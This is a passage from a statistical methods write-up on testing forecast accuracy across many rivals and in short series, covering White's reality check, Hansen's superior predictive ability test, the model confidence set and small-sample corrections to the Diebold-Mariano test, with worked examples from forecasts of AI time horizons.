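so that a positive number means the rival did better. Let μₖ be its expected value and d̄ₖ its average over the n outcomes. White's null hypothesis is that no rival beats the reference:

μₖ ≤ 0 for every k

The test statistic is the largest average, scaled by the square root of n:

V = max √n × d̄ₖ

It is hard to know how large V would be by chance, because V's distribution depends on which situation under the null hypothesis holds. These situations range from rivals that all equal the reference to rivals that are all far worse. White uses the least favourable case, in which every μₖ is zero. False alarms are most likely there, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate in that case has a rate of at most 5% in all the others.

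Even in the least favourable case, there is no convenient formula for the distribution of V, because it is the maximum of many correlated variables. One solution is to estimate all the variances and covariances and simulate from them, but their number grows with the square of the number of rivals. White prefers the bootstrap, which creates artificial records by resampling the real one. The version he adopts is the stationary bootstrap of Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano:

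1. Pick one of the n dates at random and copy the loss differences of all the rivals on that date.
2. With probability q, pick another date at random. Otherwise move to the next date, going back to the first after the last. Copy the loss differences again, and continue until the artificial record has n entries.
3. Calculate each rival's average d̄ₖ* in the artificial record, and write down V* = max √n × (d̄ₖ* − d̄ₖ).
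4. Repeat the first three steps 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the V* values that exceed V.

With 12 monthly results and q = 1/3, an artificial record might consist of months 5, 6, 7, 8, 2, 3, 11, 12, 1, 2, 9 and 10. Runs of neighbouring months preserve the correlation between successive loss differences. Their average length is about 1/q, so q should be smaller when that correlation is stronger. Using the same months for every rival preserves the correlation between rivals, which makes the test less strict than Bonferroni's correction when curves are similar. Subtracting d̄ₖ in the third step gives every rival an average of zero across the artificial records, which is the least favourable case.

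The analyst must choose q. The Python package arch, which researchers could use for these tests, sets the block length to the square root of the number of results by default, but its documentation advises choosing a length that suits the data. Whatever the length, the bootstrap can only resample the existing results, which is a serious limitation when there are only about ten.

White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He took 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use, such as recent momentum, and formed 3,654 equations, one from every combination of three indicators. The reference was an equation with only a constant, which represents the view that returns are unpredictable. The best equation predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of 758 days, against 50.8% for the reference. The reality check, which accounts for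 the search across all the equations, gave it a p-value of 0.204. Testing it as though it were the only equation gave 0.0036, which looks like strong evidence of predictive power.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies 0.0036 by 3,654, which gives a number far above 1, so it could not have found a significant result. A search over about 63 independent equations would have raised the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.204. By this rough measure, the 3,654 equations were so similar that they were equivalent to only a few dozen independent ones. White also tracked the p-value as he added equations one at a time. It fell whenever a new equation beat all the earlier ones, and otherwise rose slowly, with long flat stretches. Including many similar curves therefore need not prevent the test from detecting a good one.

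Several researchers can also use this procedure to share one search. If they agree on the resampled dates, each can pass on just the current V and the list of V* values, and the next can add more curves without needing the earlier forecasts. In principle, people who publish curves for METR's time horizons could keep a common record this way. Without one, the p-value accounts only for the curves that a single analyst tried, not for those that others tried on the same data.

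### Hansen's two changes

The economist Peter Hansen published a more powerful version of the reality check in 2005, called the test for superior predictive ability. The two tests differ in how they measure each rival's lead and how they treat rivals that did badly.

Hansen's first change is to divide each average by its standard error:

T = max √n × d̄ₖ / ω̂ₖ

Here ω̂ₖ² is an estimate of the long-run variance of rival k's loss differences. If no rival has a positive average loss difference, Hansen sets T to zero. Without dividing by ω̂ₖ, one rival with highly variable loss differences can determine the critical value for all of them.

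Hansen illustrated this with two rivals whose statistics, √n × d̄ₖ, are independent and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The first rival is exactly as good as the reference, and the second is better, so its statistic has an expected value of 2. The reality check's 5% critical value is 3.30, almost entirely because of the first rival's noise. The second rival's statistic exceeds that value only about 10% of the time. The first's exceeds it by luck 5% of the time, so the total power is about 14%, and roughly a third of the rejections are due to the wrong rival. Dividing each statistic by its standard error gives a critical value of 1.95 and a power of 53%.

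The second change concerns poor rivals. The reality check calculates its critical value for the least favourable case, in which every rival is as good as the reference. Each hopeless forecast therefore raises that value, even though it has no chance of winning. The table shows the effect on one good rival whose expected lead is 2.5 standard errors. All the rivals are independent and have the same standard error, so the first change makes no difference here.

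| Hopeless rivals in the comparison | Critical value, in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 80% |
| 9 | 2.57 | 47% |
| 99 | 3.28 | 22% |

Somebody who wanted to protect the reference could therefore add bad forecasts to the comparison. An analyst could also protect it unintentionally. For example, if the reference for METR's time horizons is an exponential, the analyst may include a linear trend in minutes for completeness, though nobody expects it to do well.

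Hansen's remedy is to recentre only the rivals that are not clearly poor. In the reality check, the bootstrap shifts every rival's average to zero. In Hansen's test, a rival keeps its own bad average if

√n × d̄ₖ / ω̂ₖ ≤ −√(2 log log n)

where the logarithms are natural. Such a rival hardly ever produces the largest value in an artificial record, so it has almost no effect on the critical value. In the table, the power would return to about 80% in every row. If the first rival in the two-rival example were hopeless instead of equal to the reference, the reality check would have a power of 10% and Hansen's test 64%.

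The threshold moves away from zero slowly, from 1.48 standard errors below it for 20 results to 1.75 for 100 and 1.97 for 1,000. As the sample grows, a rival that is truly worse than the reference falls further below the threshold, and an equally good rival becomes less likely to cross it. But with 20 results, an equally good rival still has about a 7% chance of falling below the threshold. When that happens, the critical value is too low and false alarms become more likely.

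The software manual *Testing for Superior Predictive Ability using Ox* (Hansen, Kim and Lunde, 2003) explains how to report this uncertainty with three p-values. The upper one assumes that every rival is as good as the reference. The lower one assumes that every rival that did worse than the reference really is worse by the average amount observed, however small. The main p-value uses Hansen's threshold and lies between them. A wide gap between the upper and lower values means that the result depends on how the test treats the weaker rivals.

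Neither change corrects for forecasts left out of the test. If an analyst tries 20 curves and enters only the best three, the test corrects for a search over three curves, not 20. The comparison has to include every curve that the analyst would have reported if it had beaten the reference.

### Two exclusions

Hansen's theory requires the vector of all the rivals' loss differences to be stationary, so a single rival that drifts away from the reference breaks this condition. If the reference is an exponential, a superexponential fitted once in 2025 could easily drift in this way. Resampling then adds to the problem by mixing early and late results as though they were interchangeable.

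Hansen also excludes curves that a forecaster keeps refitting to all the data so far, because their expected losses change as the window expands. Expanding windows are an obstacle for Giacomini and White's test too. Hansen's theory can therefore cover published forecasts and forecasts fitted on rolling windows, but not exponentials refitted to every time horizon since 2019.

White's theory allows an expanding window under conditions similar to West's for two forecasts. Errors in the estimated parameters must have a negligible effect in large samples, and the data must be stationary. Nested curves then cause the same problem as in the Diebold-Mariano test, for instance if the reference is an exponential and every rival is a more flexible formula that includes it as a special case.

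In early simulations by Ryan Sullivan and White, which White cites, the reality check usually rejected too rarely, although not always. The choice of q mattered little, and the bootstrap was more accurate when there were fewer extreme losses. Squared errors in AI forecasting can easily be extreme, because missing a single release by three doublings adds nine to a curve's total loss.

### Why a high p-value does not vindicate the reference

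A high p-value means the results give no strong evidence against the reference. The reference may be the best forecast, or the record may be too short to show that a rival is better. Hansen, Kim and Lunde recommend using the critical value to judge which is more likely, because it shows how well a rival would have had to do to provide strong evidence against the reference.

Suppose an analyst compares eight rivals with a reference on 24 results, the rivals' averages are independent, and each loss difference has a standard deviation of one squared doubling. The 5% critical value is 2.49 standard errors, so a rival has to beat the reference by an average of 0.51 squared doublings. If the reference has an average loss of 0.6, only a nearly perfect rival could do that. A rival with a true advantage of 0.25, which would cut the loss by about 40%, would pass one time in ten.

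The outcome can therefore depend on which forecast the analyst makes the reference. A test on a short record will probably fail to reject an exponential reference in favour of a superexponential, and it may also fail to reject the superexponential if the two are swapped. Either result, reported alone, could look like support for the curve used as the reference.

### Finding all the good forecasts

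A rejection from the reality check or Hansen's test shows that at least one rival beats the reference, but not which ones. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, describe a way to identify them in steps. The analyst first rejects equality for every rival whose statistic exceeds the critical value for the whole set. The analyst then removes those rivals and calculates a new critical value from the rest, which is lower because fewer rivals remain. This continues until a step produces no more rejections.

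With eight independent rivals, the first critical value is 2.49. If three rivals exceed it, the critical value for the other five falls to 2.32, so a rival with a statistic of 2.4 that failed at first now counts as better than the reference. In large samples, the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of making any false rejections. Romano and Wolf, like Hansen, advise dividing by the standard errors where possible.

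When there is no natural reference, an analyst can use the model confidence set. Hansen, Lunde and Nason designed it in *The Model Confidence Set* (2011) to contain the best forecast, or all the best if several are tied, with a stated probability such as 95%. A "model" here can be any forecast, including one that doesn't come from an equation.

The procedure starts with all the forecasts and tests whether they have the same expected loss. One version calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic for every pair (28 pairs for eight forecasts) and takes the largest in absolute value. A bootstrap supplies the critical value. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the forecast with the worst result in any single pairing and tests the rest again. This continues until the test fails to reject, and the remaining forecasts make up the set.

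Running many tests doesn't add to the risk of wrongly removing one of the best forecasts, provided the sample is large enough. As long as a clearly worse forecast remains, the analyst will remove that one instead. A best forecast is at risk only once all the inferior ones have gone, and the test at that point wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. If it doesn't reject, the procedure stops, so there are no further chances for error.

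Each forecast also gets its own p-value, equal to the highest p-value of any test up to its removal. Suppose the first three tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The third forecast removed gets 0.04 instead of 0.02, because an analyst working at the 3% level would have stopped after the second test and kept that forecast. A forecast's p-value is not the probability that it is the best.

The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. A long, informative record may leave only one forecast in the set, while a short one may leave them all. Hansen and colleagues applied the method to 25 equations for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, scoring each by its fit to quarterly data from 1979 to 2006. All the surviving equations included the previous quarter's rate. One included nothing else and others added inflation or economic activity, so even 28 years of data were not enough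 to tell these equations apart.

An analyst who has a reference forecast can check whether it is in the model confidence set. If it is not, some other forecast is significantly better. One could also build a confidence set by running Hansen's earlier test once with each forecast as the reference, but with eight forecasts, each test would have to use the 0.625% level to keep the overall error rate at 5%. That stricter level reduces power, and the model confidence set avoids much of this loss.

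Some of the original evidence for the method was wrong. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”*, report that a programming error combined one test statistic with an elimination rule meant for another. The error affected one set of simulations and an application to inflation forecasts, but not the interest-rate results. After redoing the work, they recommend the version based on the largest difference between any two forecasts, because it produces smaller sets that still contain the best forecast often enough.

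The exclusions in Hansen's earlier test also apply to this method. It requires stationary loss differences, and Hansen and colleagues urge caution when forecasts depend on estimated parameters, especially when the curves are nested. The set also covers only the forecasts compared. If all of them assume that growth never slows, the best may still be worse than one that nobody included.

### Searching over split points and windows

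An analyst who compares only two curves can still snoop by trying different dates to separate the data for the first fit from the results to forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied this problem for nested equations refitted with an expanding window. They considered an analyst who tries every split that leaves between 10% and 90% of the data for the first fit and reports the lowest p-value. If the larger equation has one useless extra parameter, a 5% test will find it better about 15% of the time. With five, this rises to nearly 22%.

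Late splits are the most dangerous. Trying only those between 80% and 90% of the data is enough to push the false-alarm rate above 10%. The critical values help to explain this. Hansen and Timmermann's statistic is the total squared error of the smaller equation minus that of the larger one, divided by the variance of the errors. When the larger equation has two extra parameters and a fraction ρ of the data goes into the first fit, they derive a 5% critical value of

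2 × [ln ρ − √(1 − ρ) × ln 0.10]

This formula assumes that the errors have a constant variance. It gives a critical value of 1.87 if the data are split in the middle and 1.25 if they are split at 90%. A single outcome can produce a lead of 1.25 if the smaller equation misses it by 1.5 standard deviations and the larger one by 1. For a split at 10%, the critical value is −0.24, so the larger equation can win the test even with a slightly higher total squared error. The value is negative because the formula adjusts for the larger equation's two extra parameters, which are estimated from very little data.

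Early splits also have the most power, since they leave the most results for the comparison. Analysts who reserve only the last few results for testing are therefore least likely to detect a real advantage, and they are also most likely to find a spurious one.

Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search by treating the lowest p-value as a test statistic and working out its distribution. To keep the actual false-alarm rate at 5%, the lowest p-value must be below 1.3% when there is one extra parameter and below 1.1% when there are two. For trend curves, an analyst would again have to find the thresholds by simulation.

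Researchers are similarly free to choose the length of a rolling window. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, note that studies of monthly exchange rates had used windows of 93, 104, 120 and 216 observations, and usually reported results for just one. Researchers who try many windows and report the best result will find false advantages too often, but those who use only one may miss a real advantage, for instance if the relationship held for only part of the period and the window was too long to capture it.

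Their solution is to calculate the test for every window size between, say, 15% and 85% of the sample and use the largest or average statistic, with critical values that allow for the search. In their study of exchange rates, the evidence for economic equations became stronger when they considered many windows, so a search corrected in this way can add power as well as remove false positives. The theory for non-nested equations requires stationary data under the null hypothesis, which excludes structural breaks.

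For AI forecasts, the equivalent choice is how far back to start the fit. An exponential fitted to releases since 2019 has a longer doubling time than one fitted to releases since 2024, so the two give different forecasts for the next release. An analyst should either fix the starting date before looking at the results or enter each date tried as a separate rival in Hansen's test.

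## Size and power in short series

The critical values for these tests come from theory about long series, but someone comparing forecasts of AI progress may have only nine releases to score. With so few, the standard tests too often indicate a difference between equally accurate forecasts. Corrections remove most of these false positives, but the corrected tests can detect only large differences in accuracy.

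### Why the normal limit is too generous

The Diebold-Mariano statistic would be close to normal even in fairly short series if the analyst knew the long-run variance, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same few loss differences. When the estimate is too low by chance, the statistic is too large, and the test may reject for that reason alone. The estimate is also too low on average, because it uses deviations from the sample average, which is closer to the data than the true mean is.

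Both problems arise even in the simplest case, where the nine loss differences are independent and normal. If their expected value is zero, a test that rejects when the statistic is beyond ±1.96 gives a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Correlation between results makes matters worse, because the analyst must also estimate covariances. The normal limit assumes that the bandwidth, which determines how many covariances enter the estimate, is a negligible fraction of the number of results. *Density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2022) points out that this fraction can be substantial in forecast comparisons. With nine results and a bandwidth of three, it is a third.

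### Negative variance estimates

Diebold and Mariano's variance estimate can be negative for forecasts more than one period ahead. Harvey and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating 10,000 pairs of equally accurate forecasts for each combination of lead time and series length. The table shows the share of negative estimates when the forecast errors were uncorrelated over time.

| Lead time | 8 results | 16 results | 32 results | 64 results |
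|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 periods | 17.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 6 periods | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Correlated errors made negative estimates somewhat rarer. Negative estimates also occur outside simulations. Harvey and colleagues cite two economic studies in which they occurred, one with 18 forecasts and the other with 24.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects. With eight results and a lead time of six periods, this rule produced false alarms 47% of the time in a test at the 10% level. Never rejecting when the estimate is negative kept the rate at or below about 16% in all the simulations, but this rule reduces the test's power. An estimate that cannot be negative, used with the same critical value, still produced false alarms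 up to 47% of the time.

### Corrections for nine results

The simplest correction dates from 1997, when David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the Diebold-Mariano statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where n is the number of results and h is the lead time in periods. The factor approximately corrects the downward bias in the variance estimate. The analyst then compares the corrected statistic with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal.

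With nine results, the correction factor is 0.94 for forecasts one period ahead and 0.72 for forecasts three periods ahead. The 5% two-sided critical value from the t distribution is 2.31, so the uncorrected statistic must exceed 2.45 in the first case and 3.20 in the second, instead of 1.96. For forecasts one period ahead, the corrected test is the ordinary t-test on the average loss difference. For forecasts h periods ahead, the corrected test doesn't account for correlation beyond h − 1 periods, so it can still reject too often when errors persist.

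Fixed-smoothing theory holds the bandwidth, as a fraction b of the series length, at its actual value. The variance estimate then stays noisy however long the series gets, and the critical values account for that noise. Standard theory instead assumes that this fraction becomes negligible as the series grows, so that the variance estimate approaches the true variance.

Coroneo and Iacone applied this theory to the Diebold-Mariano test in two versions. The first uses the Bartlett kernel, a set of weights that decline in a straight line with distance and guarantee that the estimate is not negative. They set the bandwidth to the square root of n, rounded down. With nine results it is three, and the estimate is

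σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(⅔γ̂₁ + ⅓γ̂₂)

The 5% two-sided critical value is

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

For b = 3/9 this comes to about 2.98.

The second version measures slow waves in the loss differences. For each whole number j from 1 to m, the analyst calculates

Pⱼ = (1/n) × [(Σ dₜ cos(2πjt/n))² + (Σ dₜ sin(2πjt/n))²]

The series of loss differences can be split into waves, with wave j completing j cycles over the whole record. If the loss differences stay high for several releases and then low for several more, the slow waves are strong. The average strength of the m slowest waves estimates the long-run variance. This estimate combines 2m squared terms, so it cannot be negative, and the test statistic approximately follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of n, rounded down. For nine results, that gives two waves, four degrees of freedom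 and a critical value of 2.78.

These bandwidth rules are compromises, because a wider bandwidth, or fewer waves, usually brings the size closer to 5% but reduces power. The software for these tests in *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) uses a competing rule by default, which sets the Bartlett bandwidth to 1.3 times the square root of n, rounded up. For nine results, this gives a bandwidth of four and raises the critical value from 2.98 to 3.32. That difference could easily decide the outcome of the test, so the analyst should choose the rule before calculating the statistic.

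The same corrections work for probability forecasts, because the test needs only a series of loss differences. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo applied them to forecasts that divide the possible outcomes into intervals and give each a probability. One of their loss functions, the ranked probability score, uses cumulative probabilities, so it penalises a forecast less for putting probability close to the outcome than far from it. Suppose the outcome falls in the highest of three intervals. From lowest to highest, one forecaster gave the intervals probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and another gave them 60%, 10% and 30%. The first scores 0.50 and the second 0.85, where lower is better, although both gave the correct interval the same probability.

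### How well the corrections work

Coroneo and Iacone (2015) simulated equally accurate forecasts with 40 and 120 results in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, an early version of their work. The errors were correlated in the way that forecasts with longer lead times produce. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level gave a false alarm.

| Test | 40 results, 2 periods ahead | 40 results, 6 periods ahead | 120 results, 2 periods ahead | 120 results, 6 periods ahead |
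|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 7.7% | 19.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Bartlett weights, normal critical value | 8.5% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Bartlett weights, fixed-smoothing critical value | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Slow waves, t critical value | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The third row uses a wider bandwidth than the second, as well as a different critical value. A wider bandwidth alone does not help. Shin and Schor tried their default bandwidth on series of 25 results, with forecasts one period ahead. With the normal critical value, the test gave false alarms about 14% of the time, twice as often as the original Diebold-Mariano test. With the fixed-smoothing critical value, the rate fell to 4%. For forecasts 12 periods ahead, the false alarm rate was 35% for the original test, 13% for the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version and 8% for the fixed-smoothing version.

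Forty results is more than most records of AI forecasts contain. Harvey and colleagues tried series as short as eight and found that the slow-wave test still had about the right size in most cases. The main exception was a long lead time with strongly correlated errors. With two waves and a lead time of six periods, the test at the 10% level gave false alarms 24% of the time. Using only one wave lowered the rate to 10%.

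The corrections also changed conclusions when Coroneo and Iacone compared American survey forecasts with a random walk, which predicts no change. The original test gave a statistic of 2.83 in favour of the survey for current-quarter unemployment over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, which looks highly significant. But neighbouring loss differences had a correlation of 0.67, which the original test does not account for at this lead time. The statistic fell to 1.81 with Bartlett weights and 1.57 with slow waves, neither of which is significant at the 10% level. The European Central Bank's survey of forecasters also lost its apparent advantage in predicting economic growth one year ahead, for which the original test had given a statistic of 2.09 over 44 quarters.

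Sometimes the choice of critical value alone determines whether a test rejects. Shin and Schor tested the American survey's forecasts of current-quarter growth over the same 40 quarters. A Bartlett estimate with a narrow bandwidth gave a statistic of 2.24, and one with a bandwidth of nine gave 2.26. The first is significant against the normal critical value of 1.96, but the second is not against the fixed-smoothing value of 2.64. With fixed-smoothing critical values at every bandwidth, the test rejected only at bandwidths of one, two and three.

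These cases show that 40 quarters provide weaker evidence than the original test suggests, but the surveys may still have been better than a random walk.

### How many results a test needs

A simple case shows how power depends on the number of results. Suppose one forecast is right except for independent noise ε with standard deviation s, and the other is too low by a constant gap g. The noise includes measurement error and the scatter of releases around the trend. The loss of the second forecast minus the loss of the first is

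(ε + g)² − ε² = g² + 2gε

The difference has a mean of g² and a standard deviation of 2gs. The noise affects both forecasts equally, so it doesn't change the mean, but it makes the difference harder to detect.

For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the mean has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors above zero. The standard error is 2gs/√n, so the number of results needed is

n ≈ 2.49² × (2gs/g²)² ≈ 25s²/g²

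This is a normal approximation, which treats the noise level as known. The table also gives the number needed for an ordinary t-test, which estimates the noise from the data. The last column shows how much lower the correct forecast's mean squared error is.

| Gap between the forecasts | Results needed, normal approximation | Results needed, t-test | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
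| Half of s | 99 | 101 | 20% |
| Equal to s | 25 | 27 | 50% |
| 1.5 times s | 11 | 13 | 69% |
| Twice s | 6 | 8 | 80% |

If s is one doubling, an analyst needs about 25 releases to detect that a forecast is consistently too low by a factor of two, but only six to eight if s is half a doubling. All these numbers are for independent results and a constant gap. Correlation between releases would usually raise them, while a growing gap makes later releases more informative than earlier ones.

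The formula also shows that economists often reserve too few results for testing. *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation* concludes that the usual 5 to 20 periods are far too few to detect a 20% to 30% reduction in mean squared error. In the constant-gap case, detecting such reductions would take between 58 and 99 results. Ashley (2003) also considers how large an improvement has to be when the number of results is limited, for example to 40. By the formula, 40 results give 80% power if the improvement is about 38%. With nine results and a t-test, the gap has to be about 1.8 times s, which corresponds to a 77% reduction.

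The Diebold-Mariano test can have low power even when two forecasts are far apart, if both are wrong. If the gap between them is constant, the test is equivalent to testing whether outcomes are on average above or below the midpoint of the two forecasts. Suppose an exponential forecast is half a doubling too low and a superexponential forecast is one doubling too high. They are 1.5 doublings apart, but their midpoint is only a quarter of a doubling too high. If s is one doubling, showing that the exponential is better would take about 99 results. If the exponential were exactly right and the gap were still 1.5 doublings, 11 would be enough.

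The constant-gap case is favourable in one respect, because both forecasters face the same noise. Harvey and colleagues simulated forecasters whose errors were independent, so the loss difference contained the noise of both. They made the less accurate forecast much worse in the shorter series to keep power roughly similar across series lengths. The table shows power at the 10% level for forecasts one period ahead, after they adjusted the critical values to give each test the right size.

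| Results | Mean squared error of the worse forecast, relative to the better | Power, Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold test | Power, slow-wave test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 times | 71% | 56% |
| 16 | 7 times | 82% | 66% |
| 32 | 3 times | 68% | 59% |
| 64 | 2 times | 70% | 64% |

With eight results, the better test failed to detect even a twelvefold difference in mean squared error 29% of the time. The slow-wave test missed it 44% of the time with two waves and 64% with one. Protecting against correlation therefore substantially reduces power in very short series. Coroneo and Iacone found that with 40 results, estimating the variance rather than knowing it lowered power only slightly, especially with Bartlett weights.

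Harvey and colleagues recommend the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold test for forecasts one period ahead and the slow-wave test for longer lead times. For AI forecasts, the first recommendation applies only if the loss differences show little correlation. Nine results are too few to check this with any confidence, because the sample correlation between neighbouring differences has a standard error of about a third.

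### The bootstrap with nine results

The stationary bootstrap that supplies the critical values for White's reality check and Hansen's test has very little to resample when there are only nine results. Suppose a rival's loss differences against the reference, in squared doublings, are

0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 2.4, 0.4, −0.1, 0.4

Positive numbers mean the rival forecast was more accurate. The average is 0.4, but two thirds of the total comes from the sixth release, where the reference forecast was far off.

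If blocks average three results in length, one artificial record might contain results 5, 6, 7, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which include the sixth release twice and average 0.69. Another might contain results 8, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and 3, which omit the sixth release and average 0.09. About 26% of artificial records omit that release. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends mainly on how often one result appears, and it cannot be used to estimate how common such large misses are.

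The artificial averages also vary too little. Even when the real loss differences are independent, their deviations from the sample average are slightly negatively correlated, because they have to add up to zero. Blocks carry this negative correlation into the artificial records. The expected variance of an artificial average, as a fraction of the true variance, is

(1 − 1/n) − (2/n) Σ (1 − k/n)(1 − q)ᵏ, summing over k from 1 to n − 1

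where 1/q is the average block length. For nine results and blocks of three, this is 0.89 − 0.30 = 0.59. With 40 results and the same block length it would be 0.88.

The critical value is therefore too low. If the loss differences are independent and normal, and the bootstrap distribution is roughly normal, a reality check with one rival and nine results gives a false alarm about 13% of the time at the 5% level. Hansen's test has the same problem. It calculates each rival's standard error only once, from the real record, and reuses it in every artificial record, so dividing by the standard error doesn't change the test's result when there is only one rival.

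With several rivals, Hansen's test is likely to pick one whose standard error happens to be much too small. The same approximation puts the false-alarm rate at about 35% for eight independent rivals that are all exactly as good as the reference. Hansen's treatment of poor rivals adds to the risk. With nine results, the test treats a rival as clearly poor if it falls only 1.25 standard errors below zero. An equally good rival falls below that threshold about 11% of the time even if the standard error is correct, and nearly 19% of the time if the standard error comes from this bootstrap.

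Coroneo and Iacone avoided part of the problem with a bootstrap that recalculates the standard error in every artificial record, so that the critical values allow for the noise in that estimate. In simulations with 40 and 120 results, the test had the right size at every level of correlation they tried. But they compared only two forecasts, and recalculating the standard error does not add information to a record of nine results.

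If the loss differences are roughly normal and uncorrelated over time, a safer choice for nine results is a separate t-test for each rival with Bonferroni's correction. With eight rivals, each has to beat the reference by 3.21 standard errors, compared with 1.86 for a single rival chosen in advance. A correct rival has an 80% chance of passing if the reference is consistently off by about 2.8 times s. If s is half a doubling, that is an error of a factor of about 2.6. Analysts with so few results can therefore gain a good deal of power by naming one or two rivals before the results arrive.

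## Trends, breaks and jumps in the loss difference

The calculations of size and power so far assumed that the expected loss difference between two forecasts stays the same from one release to the next. A rising time horizon does not violate this assumption if the forecasts' errors, measured in doublings, stay about the same size. But rival forecasts predict different shapes of growth, so they move further apart over time and the expected loss difference changes.

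### Curves that move apart

Suppose two forecasters publish curves on the same day. Each curve gives the number of doublings in the time horizon t years later:

curve A: 3t

curve B: 3t + 0.5t²

On curve A, the time horizon doubles three times per year. Curve B starts at the same rate but rises to four doublings per year after one year and five after two. One of the curves is correct, and measured results scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. When the curves are g doublings apart, the wrong curve's loss minus the correct curve's has a mean of g² and a standard deviation of 2 × 0.5 × g = g. For a single result, the signal-to-noise ratio of this loss difference (its mean divided by its standard deviation) is therefore also g.

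| Time since publication | Gap in doublings | Expected loss difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance that the correct curve is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 55% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 24 months | 2 | 4 | 2 | 98% |

Early results provide almost no evidence about which curve is right. If the gap stayed at its six-month size, an analyst would need about 400 independent results for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even with a result every month, the expected average loss difference over the first year is only 0.86 standard errors from zero. A single result at 24 months is more informative than the first twelve monthly results combined.

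The average over the whole period doesn't estimate a fixed quantity either, because its expected value depends on when the analyst stops. With monthly results, that value is 0.06 squared doublings after one year, 0.89 after two and 4.3 after three. Over two years, the last six months contribute three quarters of the expected total and the first year only 3%.

The stopping date can determine which forecast wins. Suppose neither curve is right and growth is steady at 3.2 doublings a year. Curve B is closer for the first 9.6 months, because its slight acceleration makes up for a starting rate that is too low. After that it overshoots too far, and curve A is closer. If results arrive evenly, B has the lower expected loss over any period shorter than a year, the two are equal over exactly one year, and A has the lower expected loss over any longer period.

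Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, test the null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate on average over the dates in the sample, even if each is better at different times. They accept that this hypothesis can be true for one period and false for another.

The Diebold-Mariano test works poorly for this hypothesis because it estimates the long-run variance from deviations around a single overall average. If the expected loss difference drifts, early deviations mostly have one sign and late ones the other. Neighbouring deviations then look strongly correlated, and the test counts the drift as noise. In one simulation by Harvey and colleagues, the expected loss difference moved smoothly from −0.5 to 0.5 over 75 results, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The forecasts were equally accurate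 on average, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected the hypothesis about 5% of the time, but it did so only 0.2% of the time.

Such a low false-alarm rate comes with a loss of power. After two years of monthly results on curves A and B, the expected average loss difference of 0.89 is 4.6 times its true standard error, which is very strong evidence. But with Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of four, the estimated long-run variance is typically about 5.1, of which noise accounts for only 0.9. The test statistic is then about 1.9, well below the fixed-smoothing critical value of 2.46.

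### Forecasts issued on one date

Forecasts from one curve on one date, such as the line Kwa and colleagues fitted in 2025, share the same slope error. If the line rises by 3 doublings a year and the true rate is 3.6, the forecast will be about 0.6 of a doubling too low after one year, 0.9 after 18 months and 1.2 after two years. All three misses have the same cause. The later ones help to measure the slope error more precisely, but they are not fresh evidence about the forecaster's skill.

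Errors from the same forecast are strongly correlated across years. Suppose a forecaster's slope errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Over many such forecasts, the errors one and two years after publication would have a correlation of 0.63, and those two and three years after publication 0.85. The Diebold-Mariano test requires dependence to fade as results get further apart, but an error in the slope affects every result, and its effect grows each year.

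Suppose two equally skilled forecasters each publish one line, with independent slope errors of this size. If six releases appear around the middle of the third year, one of the lines will be closer on all six about half the time, compared with 3.1% if the results were independent. Such a sweep is good evidence that one line is closer to the truth, but its forecaster may only have been lucky with the slope.

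The record contains only one slope error from each forecaster, so estimating the long-run variance more carefully cannot reveal how much such errors vary. To observe more of them, an analyst would need to collect forecasts issued on different dates and compare them at the same lead time, such as one year. Even then, forecasters who fit their curves to largely the same past results will repeat some of their errors.

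### Strong dependence

Coroneo and Iacone (2021) simulated how the Diebold-Mariano test behaves when loss differences are strongly correlated over time but do not drift in a fixed direction. Each loss difference, measured from its mean, was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new random shock. The table shows what they found for a slow-wave test at the 5% level with 50 results and three waves. In the last column, one forecast has a real advantage equal to the standard deviation of a shock.

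| Correlation between neighbours (ρ) | Rejections when the forecasts are equally accurate | Rejections when one is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 38% |
| 0.975 | 57% | 58% |
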